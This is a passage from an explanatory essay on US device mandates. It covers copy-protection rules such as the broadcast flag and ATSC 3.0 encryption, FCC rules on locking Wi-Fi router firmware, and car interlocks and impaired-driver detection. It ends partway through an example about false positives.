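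Computers fall outside the act, which covers a device only if its maker designed or marketed the recording function primarily for copying music. This exemption mattered little until people began keeping music on their computers. In 1998 the record industry's trade association sued Diamond Multimedia over the Rio, a pocket player that stored MP3 files and had no serial copy control. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Diamond in June 1999. The Rio could copy music only from a computer's hard drive. The act defines a digital musical recording as an object that contains only sounds and material incidental to them. A hard drive also holds programs and other data, so copying from one did not bring the Rio under the act. The computer itself was exempt because recording music was not its primary purpose.

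After that ruling, a listener could copy a CD to a computer and from there to a pocket player, and the law did not require either device to check for earlier copies. The act is still in force, but it applies to a kind of recorder that few people now use.

The second mandate, in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, required analogue video cassette recorders to respond to Macrovision, a signal that film studios were already putting on tapes. A video recorder has a circuit that measures reference pulses in a hidden part of the picture signal and adjusts the recording level to match. Macrovision adds false pulses there, so the recorder misjudges the signal and makes a dark or unstable copy, while most televisions show the original normally. The recorder needed no special detector, but a manufacturer could have defeated Macrovision by using a different circuit, which the law prohibited.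 The industry had agreed on Macrovision before Congress made it compulsory, as Senator Ernest Hollings pointed out at a hearing in February 2002 (Senate Commerce Committee, *Protecting Content in a Digital Age*, 2006).

### The Hollings bill

Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, chaired that committee and wanted to go much further. On 21 March 2002, with five other senators, he introduced the *Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act* in the U.S. Senate (2002). It would have banned the sale of any new "digital media device" without copy protection that met a federal standard. The bill defined such a device as any hardware or software that does one of three things:

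- Reproduces copyrighted works in digital form.
- Turns digital works into visible images or audible sound.
- Retrieves digital works and passes them to something that makes them visible or audible.

Copyright covers most modern writing, pictures and music, so the definition took in every personal computer and much of the software on it.

Device makers, consumer groups and copyright owners would have had a year to agree on a standard, which the FCC would then have made compulsory. If they failed, the FCC would have had about another year to write one. Either way, the requirement would have taken effect a year after the final rule. The protection would have had to be resistant to attack, upgradable and affordable. Viewers could still have recorded television programmes for their own use at home, but knowingly removing the protection from a device would have been prohibited.

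The bill also said that any software in the standard should be based on open source code. That would have let owners read the code but not remove the protection. *S. 2048*, a USENIX slide deck from a 2002 conference, lists open-source media players and general-purpose computers as likely to be illegal under the bill.

Disney and News Corporation, the owner of Fox, had argued for legislation at the hearing three weeks earlier. Michael Eisner, Disney's chief executive, cited an estimate that people were downloading more than 350,000 pirated films a day. He wanted industry to write the standard, but thought it would do so only under a deadline. Hollings argued that protection would also help the internet spread. About 80 per cent of Americans could get broadband but only 10 to 12 per cent subscribed, which he blamed on a shortage of good films and programmes online. Americans later took up broadband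 without any such mandate.

Intel's Leslie Vadasz told the senators that innovation would come to a "screeching halt" if government deliberations became part of designing a chip. He recalled that the film industry's chief lobbyist, Jack Valenti, had once likened the video recorder to the Boston Strangler, but that by 2000 video was earning the studios about $11 billion a year, more than cinemas did. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2002) predicted that the bill would freeze innovation and do nothing to prevent illegal copying.

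Eisner answered the charge that such a law would be unprecedented by listing the mandates for television tuners, digital audio recorders and video recorders. These were weak precedents, because each applied to one kind of machine and a technology that already existed, while Hollings's bill covered machines that had not been invented and relied on a standard yet to be written.

Hollings also faced opposition in the Senate, where the Judiciary Committee had jurisdiction over copyright. Its chairman, Patrick Leahy, said he could "not support" the bill, according to the MDWiki article *Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act*. The bill lapsed at the end of that Congress without a vote.

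### A flag in the broadcast signal

The studios also made a more limited request. Cable and satellite companies encrypt their programmes and can set conditions for any receiver that decrypts them, but American stations broadcast free digital television unencrypted. Peter Chernin, News Corporation's president, told the same hearing that a "broadcast flag" could protect these programmes without encryption. Five electronics companies, including Intel, licensed a widely used protection technology but had refused to require licensees to obey the flag. Chernin said that even a voluntary agreement would need legislation to bind the "rogue" companies that would never sign.

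In November 2003 the FCC adopted the broadcast flag by a regulation printed in its *Digital Broadcast Content Protection* (2003). The flag was a short code in the data tables that a digital station sends with its pictures. It did not scramble the programme, and stations could choose whether to include it. But any product made after 1 July 2005 with a demodulator, the component that turns the radio signal back into a stream of data, would have had to look for the flag and obey it. This included tuner cards for personal computers.

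A receiver that found the flag could still display the programme and send it through an analogue socket. The main restrictions were on digital copies:

- Digital outputs had to use a protection technology that the FCC had approved, or encryption that the receiver itself controlled.
- Digital recordings had to be playable only through the device that made them, unless it used an approved recording method.
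- A computer's unprotected digital connection to a monitor could carry no more than 350,000 pixels a frame, about a sixth of a full high-definition picture.

A device that had not checked for the broadcast flag had to apply similar limits to everything it received, so manufacturers could not avoid the rule by leaving out the check. Existing sets would have kept working but could not have played recordings made on the new equipment, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *FCC Adopts Digital Broadcast Flag* (2003).

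The FCC feared that without copy protection, studios would keep their best programmes for cable and satellite. It admitted that mass copying of high-definition broadcasts over the internet was "not imminent", but it wanted to act before the problem arose.

The protection had to withstand only "an ordinary user" with widely available tools, such as a soldering iron or a program for inspecting software, not tools made specially to defeat it. That is enough to stop casual copying but not redistribution over the internet, which takes only one skilled person to defeat the protection. Copying through the analogue socket was even easier, since anyone could record from it and convert the result back to digital.

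### The approved technologies

In August 2004 the FCC approved all thirteen protection technologies companies had submitted, including several from Sony and others from Microsoft, TiVo and RealNetworks. Its order, *Digital Output Protection Technology and Recording Method Certifications* (2004), describes how each would protect flagged programmes.

Intel, Sony, Hitachi, Toshiba and Matsushita together developed Digital Transmission Content Protection. Before sending a programme, a device exchanges keys with the receiving device to confirm that it follows the same rules, then encrypts the data. A household could make any number of encrypted copies of a flagged programme, but one source could serve no more than 34 devices.

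The companies also had to stop people from sending programmes to distant friends over the internet. They limited each packet of data to three routers and required the receiving device to answer within 7 milliseconds. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 7 milliseconds cannot have come from more than about 700 kilometres away. Equipment delays would make the real range much shorter.

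If somebody copied or stole a device's key, the technology's administrator could revoke it. Lists of revoked devices would spread with new programmes and new equipment, and other devices would stop exchanging programmes with any listed device. An owner could therefore lose a function after buying the device.

The thirteen approvals suggest that the FCC was not trying to favour one company. But anyone with a new way to record or transmit flagged programmes digitally would have had to apply for permission first. EFF, which helped lead the court challenge, says in its account of *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission* that the rule would have stopped the manufacture of open hardware.

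### Where authority over broadcasting ended

Nine groups representing libraries and consumers sued. To show that the rule would harm somebody, they submitted a statement from a librarian at North Carolina State University, whose library was helping a Spanish teacher put short clips from a Univision programme on a password-protected site for distance-learning students. The FCC did not dispute that this was lawful, but the flag would probably have prevented it.

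A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit unanimously struck down the rule on 6 May 2005, in *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission*. No statute gave the FCC power over what receivers do with programmes, so the commission had relied on its "ancillary" authority, an implied power to do what its other duties require. Courts accept this authority only if the subject falls within the FCC's general jurisdiction over communication by wire or radio and the rule helps the commission carry out a duty that Congress has given it.

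The flag failed the first condition. The FCC pointed out that the Communications Act of 1934 defines radio communication to include the "apparatus" for receiving it, and a television set is such an apparatus. But the definition covers only apparatus "incidental to" a transmission. The judges concluded that the FCC's general authority covers a receiver, at most, while it is receiving. The flag controlled what a set did with a programme after receiving it, when no radio communication was taking place. Under the FCC's reading, it could have regulated almost anything a television or computer did, simply because the machine could also receive a broadcast.

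The distinction between receiving a programme and storing it is less clear in engineering than in law, because a recorder can store the first minutes while the station is still sending the rest. Storing those minutes is still a separate act, because the recorder has already received them.

The FCC had also never claimed this power in more than seventy years, and Congress had passed specific laws when it wanted the commission to regulate receivers. A 1982 law, for instance, let the FCC require home electronics to withstand radio interference, which would hardly have been necessary if the commission already had general authority over receivers. Even Kathleen Abernathy, a commissioner who voted for the flag, had wondered whether the decision belonged to Congress.

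The court did not defer to the FCC on the broadcast flag because Congress had not delegated any authority over the matter, though a year later it deferred to the agency on extending CALEA to broadband. The judges did not decide whether the flag was sensible or conflicted with copyright law, so Congress remained free to revive it.

### Tuner mandates and the end of the flag

The FCC had much stronger legal authority to decide which broadcasts a television must be able to receive. The All-Channel Receiver Act of 1962 lets it require televisions to be "capable of adequately receiving" every frequency used for television broadcasting. Congress wanted to help UHF stations, which many sets at the time could not receive. In 2002 the FCC used the act to order digital tuners in new sets, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that order in 2003.

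Even the 1962 act, which covered adequate reception, did not give the FCC authority over the general design of television sets. Congress had considered letting the agency set minimum performance standards for televisions that year, but removed the provision after criticism. In 1980 the D.C. Circuit struck down an FCC standard that required better UHF reception than existing technology could provide.

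Tuner mandates also burden owners less than copy protection does. Manufacturers may object to the cost, but a viewer has no reason to remove a tuner that brings in more channels.

Broadcasters said they would ask Congress to authorise the flag, according to TV Tech's *Appeals Court Strikes Down Broadcast Flag*. Senator Ted Stevens, who had cosponsored Hollings's bill, put a version into a telecommunications bill in 2006, but Congress did not pass the bill. The FCC's *Compliance requirements for covered demodulator products* (2010) shows that the rule the court had struck down was still in the printed regulations in October 2010. The FCC deleted it in 2011 along with other obsolete media rules.

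Free television has lost at most some of the programming that the FCC feared would leave. The National Football League's contracts with CBS, Fox and NBC, for example, run through 2033, according to *ATSC 3.0 Update* (2026) from Lon.TV, a blog that campaigns against broadcast encryption. Some sport has moved to streaming services, but those services can outbid a station whether or not its signal carries a flag.

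### Encryption in ATSC 3.0

Stations could also protect their programmes by encrypting them. Next TV's *Court Won’t Salute FCC’s Broadcast Flag* described this as unlikely in 2005, because the digital sets people already owned could not decrypt broadcasts. A newer broadcasting standard, ATSC 3.0, removed that obstacle, since viewers need new equipment for it anyway. In 2017 the FCC authorised stations to adopt the standard voluntarily (FCC, 2025), but with limited exceptions they had to keep broadcasting in the older format too.

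Many ATSC 3.0 stations now encrypt their signals. A private group, the ATSC 3.0 Security Authority (A3SA), sets the conditions for building devices that decrypt them. No law requires manufacturers to accept those conditions, but a receiver that does not meet them cannot show the encrypted channels. The 1998 copyright act generally forbids breaking the encryption without permission. Broadcasters have therefore obtained much of what the flag would have given them, without needing the FCC to regulate receivers.

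NAB, the broadcasters' trade association, told the FCC that encryption stops unauthorised services from retransmitting local stations, and that A3SA's rules preserve what viewers have long been able to do. Gray, which owns local stations, said that professional sports leagues demand copy protection wherever technically feasible, according to TV Tech's *Gray Stresses Importance of DRM for NextGen TV in FCC Sports Probe* (2026).

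The main practical complaint is that some equipment cannot show the channels. SiliconDust makes the HDHomeRun, a tuner and recorder that sends programmes across a home network to other devices. According to a post in the SiliconDust forum thread *Encryption* (2026), the programmes must stay encrypted in transit, and A3SA has no decryption method for some of the receiving players, although they can play Netflix. PCWorld's *ATSC 3.0 is coming* (2025) lists Apple TV, Xbox and Roku devices among the players without the necessary support. A3SA replied in April 2026 that the "vast majority" of the 18.5 million ATSC 3.0 devices sold could decrypt the broadcasts, according to TV Tech's *A3SA* (2026). Both sides may be right, because most people watch on an ordinary television and the complaints come largely from those who do not.

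In 2025 NAB petitioned the FCC to set an end date for the older format and require ATSC 3.0 tuners in new televisions. The commission asked for comments on a tuner requirement and on whether to allow encryption, according to PolicyRisk's *FCC Proposes Ditching Old TV Signals for Next-Gen Glory*. Lon.TV's *The FCC Vote on ATSC 3.0 Opens a New Comment Period* reports that the commission also asked whether to regulate encryption itself or leave that to A3SA.

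Public Knowledge (2025), a consumer group that had helped defeat the flag, and its allies argued that granting NAB's petition would exceed the FCC's authority under the 2005 ruling. Their argument seems stronger against a rule on what receivers may copy than against a tuner requirement, for which the 1962 act gives the FCC a plausible basis. The FCC could also restrict encryption without regulating receivers, because it licenses the stations that transmit the signal.

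The FCC had not decided the encryption question by March 2026, when members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) urged it in a letter to complete the move to ATSC 3.0. The timing of the move was still unsettled that September. Winslow (2026), in *Edward Czarnecki Uses Game Theory to Assess ATSC 3.0 Transition Policies*, reported on an analysis that compared an early target date, a later one and no target date.

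Meanwhile the dispute spread to emergency alerts, which viewers cannot see on a channel their equipment cannot decrypt. Weigel Broadcasting, a station owner, said that ATSC 3.0 threatened the alert system. Winslow's *A3SA Disputes Weigel Assertions that NextGen TV Threatens EAS* (2026) reports that A3SA blamed the way two devices handled encryption. In October SiliconDust told the FCC that stations could switch off encryption in time for a nationwide alert test, according to Kurz's *SiliconDust Continues Push for Dropping 3.0 Encryption During Nationwide EAS Test* (2026). Three services did so, but most encrypted services left encryption on, according to Radio & Television Business Report's *Silicondust* (2026).

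## Radio rules and locked router firmware

The broadcast flag failed in court because it controlled what a television did after it received a programme. The FCC has clearer authority over transmitters, since preventing radio interference is one of its basic duties. In 2014 it used that authority to make manufacturers protect the software in Wi-Fi equipment against unauthorised changes. At least one large manufacturer responded by trying to stop owners from replacing any of the firmware, though the FCC said it had never wanted that.

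### How Wi-Fi disturbs weather radar

Wi-Fi in the 5 GHz band shares some frequencies with radar, including the Terminal Doppler Weather Radar that warns airports of dangerous winds. A router that uses the shared channels must check for radar before it transmits. If it detects any, it must move to another channel, or stop transmitting if none is free. Engineers call this dynamic frequency selection.

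Software controls all of this. Manufacturers sell the same hardware worldwide and use a country code to select the channels and power levels legal in each country, as CommLawBlog's *Marketing Wi-Fi Gear with Changeable Country Code Draws $200,000 Penalty and More* (2016) explains. Someone who can alter the firmware may therefore be able to switch off radar detection or use forbidden frequencies.

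The Federal Aviation Administration reported interference with its weather radar in early 2009. The FCC's *First Report and Order* (2014) says that most of the offending devices were approved only for a higher part of the band, where they did not need to detect radar. Their operators had illegally modified them and were running them at high power in elevated places. The FCC attributed no case to approved equipment that was working properly. It addressed its warnings about outdoor installations to wireless internet providers, and it took action against several companies, including AT&T. Altered software was the usual cause of the interference, but few of those responsible can have been people using a router at home.

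### The 2014 rule

The FCC's order required manufacturers to prevent unauthorized software changes in every device that uses the 5 GHz Wi-Fi bands, including laptops and phones. The protection had to cover radar detection. Manufacturers could choose their own method but had to describe it when they applied for equipment authorization.

The FCC considered and rejected three other measures:

- Making a device stop working if anybody modified its software. Cisco wanted a version of this for the radar channels, while Ericsson warned that it would mean locking or encrypting the device's whole software image.
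- Making each device broadcast its identity, so that investigators could find the source of interference.
- Checking a device's position against a database of radar sites.

The FCC thought that making devices broadcast an identity or check a database would each add too little benefit to justify the cost. Either measure would have interfered less with owners' choice of software than locking the firmware, although modified firmware could presumably have disabled those functions too.

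### Why the whole router is easier to lock

In March 2015 the FCC's engineers issued *Software Security Requirements for U-NII Devices*, which asked manufacturers to explain in their applications how each device was "protected from 'flashing' and the installation of third-party firmware such as DD-WRT". U-NII is the FCC's term for unlicensed 5 GHz equipment, and flashing means overwriting a device's firmware. DD-WRT and a similar project, OpenWrt, are free replacements that people install to get more features, or security updates after the manufacturer has stopped providing them. DD-WRT can also change a router's transmitting power.

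The guidance recommended digital signatures, among other methods. A manufacturer signs its firmware with a secret key, and the router uses a matching public key to check the signature before it accepts the file. The check can show who approved the software but not what the software will do to the radio. If it covers all the firmware, the router rejects any change the manufacturer hasn't signed, whether that change adds a harmless menu or sets an illegal power level.

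Locking only a router's radio settings takes more work than locking all of its firmware. Nearly every cheap router has its processor and radio in one package, according to Hackaday's *FCC Introduces Rules Banning WiFi Router Firmware Modification* (2015). Eric Schultz of the Prpl Foundation, an open-source group, said that manufacturers would have to rewrite drivers and redesign firmware and radios, then hope that the FCC approved the result. Kathy Giori of the chipmaker Qualcomm Atheros said in Ars Technica's *FCC: Open Source Router Software Is Still Legal* (2015) that "the easiest way to comply is to lock down the whole platform." She thought the radio could be locked separately, since people can replace the operating system on an Android phone without altering its radios. But routers usually can't use GPS, as phones can, to work out which country's rules apply.

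An FCC official told Ars Technica that most devices could lock their radio settings and still accept other firmware. That may have been true, but manufacturers had little reason to pay for that design. They also had to act by June 2016, after which they could no longer sell older models that did not meet the 2014 rule. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2015) pointed out that the FCC itself had acknowledged that locking all the firmware would be an expedient way to comply.

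Meanwhile the FCC (2015) proposed similar duties for all certified devices with software-controlled radios. Applicants would have had to name everyone allowed to change the software and explain how the device prevented others from changing it. Anyone who modified a certified device without the original applicant's permission would have needed a new certification. Volunteers who write firmware for hundreds of router models could hardly have afforded these certifications.

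### Save WiFi and the engineers' alternative

Opponents of the proposal formed a coalition called Save WiFi. More than 1,000 people sent comments to the FCC through a website run by EFF, a member of the coalition. On its LibrePlanet page, the coalition argued that owners are liable if their routers transmit illegally, yet a lock would prevent them from fixing the problem. The Software Freedom Law Center (SFLC, 2015) argued that the FCC had no authority over software that neither affects a transmitter nor causes interference.

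More than 260 engineers and other signatories went further and proposed a different mandate. Manufacturers would have had to:

- Publish and maintain the full source code of their firmware.
- Provide secure updates and let owners control them.
- Fix known security flaws within a set time.

Companies that failed to do so could have lost their certification. The engineers argued that outsiders can check whether a router obeys the radio rules only if they can read its code. They cited Volkswagen, which had just been caught using hidden software to cheat on emissions tests. They also described a bug they had fixed themselves, which had made a router repeatedly send the same data for tens of seconds and crowd out other users. On a locked router, the bug would have remained until the manufacturer fixed it.

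The weak point of their plan was that it would have left even the radio software open to change. Anyone who can repair that software can also misuse it, and such misuse had interfered with the radar. The plan would also have cost manufacturers far more than a lock, and the FCC did not adopt it.

The campaign got a clarification. In *Clearing the Air on Wi-Fi Software Updates*, published in November 2015, the FCC's chief engineer, Julius Knapp, wrote that the proposal had drawn thousands of comments from worried individuals and denied that the FCC was demanding a complete block on open-source firmware (Knapp, 2015). His office revised the guidance to cover only changes that would take a device's radio outside its approved limits. The broader proposal does not seem to have become a rule.

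### TP-Link's lock and the settlement

Locking the firmware was still the cheapest option after the clarification. TP-Link, a large router manufacturer, announced that it would limit the firmware on routers produced from 2 June 2016, according to the Benton Institute's *TP-Link blocks open source router firmware to comply with new FCC rule*. The company blamed the FCC and said that users could no longer install the current generation of open-source firmware. It added in the same statement, quoted in Techdirt's *Router Company Lazily Blocks Open Source Router Firmware* (2016), that it was excited to see how the open-source community would adapt.

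The lock may not have been very strong. DD-WRT developer Sebastian Gottschall said TP-Link had only added a region code and slightly changed the header (the block of data at the start of a firmware file). He called the change "no lock", and DD-WRT still offered versions that worked, according to Slashdot's *TP-Link Blocks Open Source Router Firmware To Comply With FCC Rules* (2016).

iFixit reported that Linksys, a competitor, still let users replace the firmware on its WRT routers, because it stored the radio settings in a separate memory location that replacement firmware could not alter. This showed that a manufacturer could protect the radio without locking everything else. But Linksys already advertised those routers to people who wanted to change the firmware, so it had a commercial reason to do so.

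In August 2016 TP-Link agreed to pay a $200,000 fine because some of its routers had a setting that let users exceed the approved power on certain channels, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Reaches $200,000 Settlement With TP-Link In Wi-Fi Router Investigation*. An FCC spokesperson told Ars Technica that this broke the rules for the 2.4 GHz band, not the new 5 GHz rules. The fine was not for the lock, but the FCC also used the settlement to address it. TP-Link promised to work with chipmakers and open-source developers so that customers could install other firmware, and to look for ways to do this while meeting the 5 GHz security rule.

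CommLawBlog's lawyers could not recall another settlement in which the FCC had imposed a condition based on a general policy rather than a specific rule. No rule required routers to accept other firmware, so TP-Link's promise to allow it did not bind its competitors.

It was unclear how much the promise would achieve, even at TP-Link. In *The FCC order does NOT say that TP-Link will allow third-party firmware!* (mtaht 2016), Dave Täht, who had helped organise the engineers' filing, doubted that the promise guaranteed anything. EFF reported that TP-Link soon added a condition that developers would have to show that their firmware gave no access to the router's frequency or power controls. Volunteers would therefore have to do some of the compliance work that TP-Link had avoided by locking its firmware.

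### Europe's unused provision

The European Union passed a similar provision within weeks of the FCC's 2014 order. Its Radio Equipment Directive requires certain equipment to accept software only if the combination of the two has been shown to comply with the rules. On its face this is stricter than the American rule, because it covers any software loaded into the equipment, and an independent developer would need proof for each combination.

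However, the provision applies only to the types of equipment that the European Commission lists in a further act, which it seems never to have adopted. European free-software groups campaigned against the provision for much the same reasons as Save WiFi. The directive's preamble also says that manufacturers should not abuse such checks to keep out independent software. The FCC said something similar only after it received complaints. But the preamble is not binding, and it would not make a separate lock any cheaper.

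### A ban based on where routers are made

By 2025 American officials worried more about who made routers than about what owners did to them. On 23 March 2026 the FCC added all consumer routers produced abroad to its Covered List, which names equipment the government considers an unacceptable risk to national security. Listed products cannot receive new equipment authorizations, so new models cannot go on sale. The FCC (2026) defined the routers by where they are produced, not by company. The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) that the restrictions are widely understood to target China.

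People can keep using the routers they own, and shops can keep selling models the FCC had already approved. Manufacturers can apply for conditional approval lasting up to 18 months if they disclose their supply chains and submit a plan to start or expand production in the United States, according to DLA Piper (2026). TP-Link says in *Our Security Commitment* that it is seeking this approval. There are few alternatives on the market, since no consumer Wi-Fi router was entirely American-made in July 2026 (Hively 2026, *There isn't a single consumer Wi-Fi router that is 100% American-made*).

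The ban uses equipment authorization, the same legal mechanism behind firmware locks, to decide which products reach the market. Unlike a firmware lock, it adds no function to the router and does not restrict its owner. A Chinese-made router approved in 2025 is as legal to use as an identical one approved in 2015, regardless of the quality of their software.

The ban would also have stopped manufacturers from repairing security flaws in millions of routers already in American homes, because the FCC's rules generally forbid changes to listed equipment after approval and count a software update as a change. The FCC's engineering office therefore waived the prohibition for updates until at least 1 March 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Consumer-Grade Routers to Covered List* (2026) and DLA Piper's own account. In May the office extended the waiver to at least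 1 January 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC reverses course, allows software updates for foreign-made drones and routers* (2026). Save WiFi had warned that locking firmware would leave flaws in routers unrepaired, and without the waiver the FCC's own security measure would have done the same.

Internet providers needed another exception because they supply routers to their customers and sometimes have to change the hardware. The FCC let AT&T make such changes and then granted a one-year waiver to members of a cable association, according to Law360's *FCC Grants ISP Biz Waiver On Router Hardware For 1 Year*. But the restrictions have spread. CNA's *FCC votes to bar sales of devices with parts from Chinese firms* (2026) reported that the FCC voted in July 2026 to bar devices containing key hardware from listed Chinese companies. By September it had also restricted new foreign-made robot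 vacuums, according to WSOC TV's *Inside the FCC ban on foreign-made robovacs, routers and drones* (2026).

### What is still locked

The 2014 rule remains in force, but the general lockout that Save WiFi feared has not happened. In November 2025, Krebs on Security (2025) suggested OpenWrt, which many TP-Link routers could run, to owners worried about a proposed ban on the company. Whether owners can replace the main firmware still depends on the manufacturer and the model.

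Some manufacturers still refuse and cite the FCC as the reason. The Software Freedom Conservancy, which defends users' rights under open-source licences, says they offer no evidence for this and often apply the lock in every country, even where American rules have no force. According to the description of its FOSDEM talk, *Is FCC-motivated lockdown justified?*, the group built a wireless router to test the claim. The conservancy campaigns against such locks, but the text of the 2014 order supports its position, since the FCC left the method to manufacturers.

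The radio's own firmware is much less open. EFF warned in 2016 that the 5 GHz rules could leave manufacturers to choose between locking this firmware and building less capable radios. The engineers had already found it closed on all the newer Wi-Fi hardware they worked with. ThinkPenguin, which sells open hardware, objected in its post *FCC Threat* that users could then neither repair the radio nor check it for spyware. A locked radio under open firmware is close to what the FCC asked for. It is harder to say whether the rule has protected the radar, because the FCC predicted in its order that the rule would prevent most interference but set no way to measure the result. The outdoor operators behind the early cases also had more skill, and more to gain from extra range, than most people who install DD-WRT at home.

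## Cars that detect an impaired driver and refuse to drive

A car that refuses to start leaves its owner without transport, whereas a locked router still connects its owner to the internet. The US government has twice set out to require cars that refuse to drive under certain conditions. In 1973 regulators ordered that new cars not start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts, and Congress banned the requirement the following year. In 2021 Congress called for cars that detect a drunk or otherwise impaired driver and stop or restrict the trip. Five years later the responsible agency has not proposed a rule, mainly because it has found no sensor accurate enough.

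### The seat-belt interlock

New American cars had to have seat belts in every seating position from 1968, but most people ignored them. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a study for Congress, cites a survey in which 1 to 6 per cent of drivers in cars from the 1968 to 1971 model years wore both lap and shoulder belts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes US vehicle safety standards, preferred airbags and automatic belts because they protect people who do nothing. When these were delayed, NHTSA turned to devices that pressed people to buckle up. Most 1972 models sold after January 1972 had a light and a buzzer that ran for at least a minute if someone in front was unbelted. Drivers silenced the buzzer by knotting the belt or leaving it buckled behind them.

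NHTSA required a seat-belt interlock from 15 August 1973 in new cars without automatic protection. It defeated the drivers' tricks by letting the engine start only if someone sat down first and then pulled out or latched the belt.

NHTSA had hardly tested the idea beforehand. The Transportation Research Board found only one earlier study that the agency had funded, which used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23 per cent of trips in cars with no reminder, on about half of trips with a buzzer and on 56 per cent with an interlock. The difference between the buzzer and the interlock was not statistically significant, so NHTSA had little evidence that the interlock would work better. A third of the drivers in each group also said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car.

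At first, the interlock did better on the road than the study had suggested. Observers at 138 sites found that 59 per cent of drivers in 1974 models wore belts, against 28 per cent in 1973 models with a buzzer. A second study, in 19 cities, found 67 per cent belt use in 1974 models. But belt use fell as owners disconnected or bypassed the interlock. In some cars they only had to unplug a connector, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*.

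The interlock caused trouble even for people who buckled up. Manufacturers had only about six months' warning, and the weight sensors in some passenger seats registered bags of groceries as unbelted people. Cars had a bypass button for such faults, but the button sometimes failed too. Only 11 to 14 per cent of Americans wore belts at the time, according to Marist Poll, so the interlock interfered with most people's habits.

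Automotive Fleet's *Air Bag Or Bag Of Wind?* (1974) reported that the House of Representatives had voted overwhelmingly to ban the requirement. The resulting law of 27 October 1974 stopped NHTSA from requiring an interlock or a buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. Owners and dealers could remove the interlocks already installed. The eight-second reminder that replaced them had almost no effect. In a test with rental cars in Phoenix, 13.1 per cent of drivers with the reminder wore belts, against 12.8 per cent without it. Belt use rose from 14 per cent in 1984 to 62 per cent in 1992, as states passed laws requiring people to buckle up.

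The episode still limits what NHTSA can do. In 1979 a federal appeals court said the agency could not do its job without considering "popular reaction" to a safety standard. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), which began the formal process of writing a rule on sensors for impaired driving, cites that decision.

### What section 24220 requires

Congress ordered the sensors in section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which became law on 15 November 2021. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, permits three designs:

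- A system that monitors how the driver performs and identifies whether the driver may be impaired.
- A system that detects whether the driver's blood alcohol concentration has reached the legal limit, 0.08 grams per decilitre in most of the country.
- A combination of the two.

Each design must also be able to "prevent or limit" the car's operation. A manufacturer might therefore comply by limiting the car to a low speed, if NHTSA's standard allowed it.

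The law requires the systems to detect impairment "passively" but does not define the word. NHTSA takes it to mean that the system works without direct action by anyone in the car. That requirement spares sober drivers a breath test before every trip, but it also rules out the breath testers that many American courts order for convicted drunk drivers, who must blow into a tube before the engine will start. NHTSA says those devices are proven to work.

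NHTSA had three years, until 15 November 2024, to issue a final rule, and manufacturers would then have had two to three years to comply. But the law also requires the standard, like other vehicle safety rules, to be practicable, meet a need for safety and be stated in objective terms. If NHTSA decides that no standard can yet do so, it may extend the deadline to November 2027 and must report to Congress every year. If there is still no rule in November 2031, it must explain why and recommend what Congress should do. This section of the law sets no penalty for missing a deadline.

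NHTSA missed the first deadline for its rule on impaired-driver detection. Even if it issues the rule on the last permitted day in 2027, manufacturers will not have to comply before late 2029. That would still be quick compared with airbags, which were available in the early 1970s but did not reach all new passenger cars until the 1998 model year, according to Roll Call's *Infrastructure law has a mandate for tech to stop drunk drivers* (2021).

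### Breath, touch and cameras

Since 2008, NHTSA and the Automotive Coalition for Traffic Safety, a non-profit, have been developing two alcohol sensors, one for breath and one for touch, in a programme called the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety.

The breath sensor draws in air and measures how much infrared light the alcohol and carbon dioxide in it absorb. Breath contains far more carbon dioxide than the air in a car, so the carbon dioxide reading shows how diluted the breath is when it reaches the sensor. If the sample is one part breath to nine parts cabin air, the alcohol in the breath is about ten times as concentrated as in the sample. The dilution also helps show whether the breath came from the driver or a passenger farther away.

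The working version requires the driver to blow at the sensor, so NHTSA does not consider it passive. In December 2021 the programme released a design of this kind for fleet vehicles, set to react at a quarter of the legal limit. Several states have been testing such sensors in their own vehicles. A sensor for the general public is harder to develop because it must work with ordinary breathing and distinguish a driver just under the limit from one just over it.

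The touch sensor shines near-infrared light into the skin of the driver's palm or fingers. Some of the light reflects back, and its spectrum shows how much alcohol is in the blood in the capillaries there. Engineers could put the sensor in the steering wheel or the start button. NHTSA tentatively counts this as passive, because the driver has to touch those parts anyway.

The coalition expected to have designs of both sensors for private cars in 2025. NHTSA told Congress in its February 2026 report, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, that neither was ready for cars sold to the public. No car in production could passively measure whether a driver had reached the legal limit.

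Cameras are much closer to the market, since many new cars already use them to check whether the driver is looking at the road. To detect drunkenness, software would combine signs from the driver's glances and face with data from the car, such as how much it wanders in its lane. Most existing systems look for drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness instead. NHTSA knew of one announced effort to put camera-based alcohol detection in production cars.

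A camera system has to infer drunkenness from behaviour that can have other causes. Researchers at the University of Iowa, working with NHTSA, developed separate algorithms for drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers. The algorithms generally did well but in rare cases classified drowsy drivers as drunk. Stopping a dangerously tired driver might be acceptable, since the law covers impairment in general, but that driver may need only a warning and a rest, while a drunk one may need hours to sober up. Cameras are also likely to miss some drunk drivers. In response to a 2020 request for information, the carmakers' trade association told NHTSA that cameras would probably be poor at spotting people who function well when drunk.

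Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), the main group behind the law, gave regulators a list of more than 240 possible technologies, Roll Call reported. But two reviews that NHTSA commissioned, both published in 2024, found no product on sale that detected alcohol impairment both accurately and passively. Most of the technologies they covered were in early research or not designed for cars.

NHTSA also needs a test that manufacturers can use to determine with certainty whether a car complies. The agency has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath to test breath sensors, and is exploring another device for touch sensors. But it cannot yet study how a car's interior affects the readings, because no production car has either type of sensor.

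### How many sober drivers would be stopped

Even a very accurate detector would make many mistakes, because sober trips vastly outnumber drunk ones. NHTSA cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips a year in the United States and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving. Suppose that every car had a detector that was right 99.9 per cent of the time about sober and impaired drivers alike, and that each episode was one trip:

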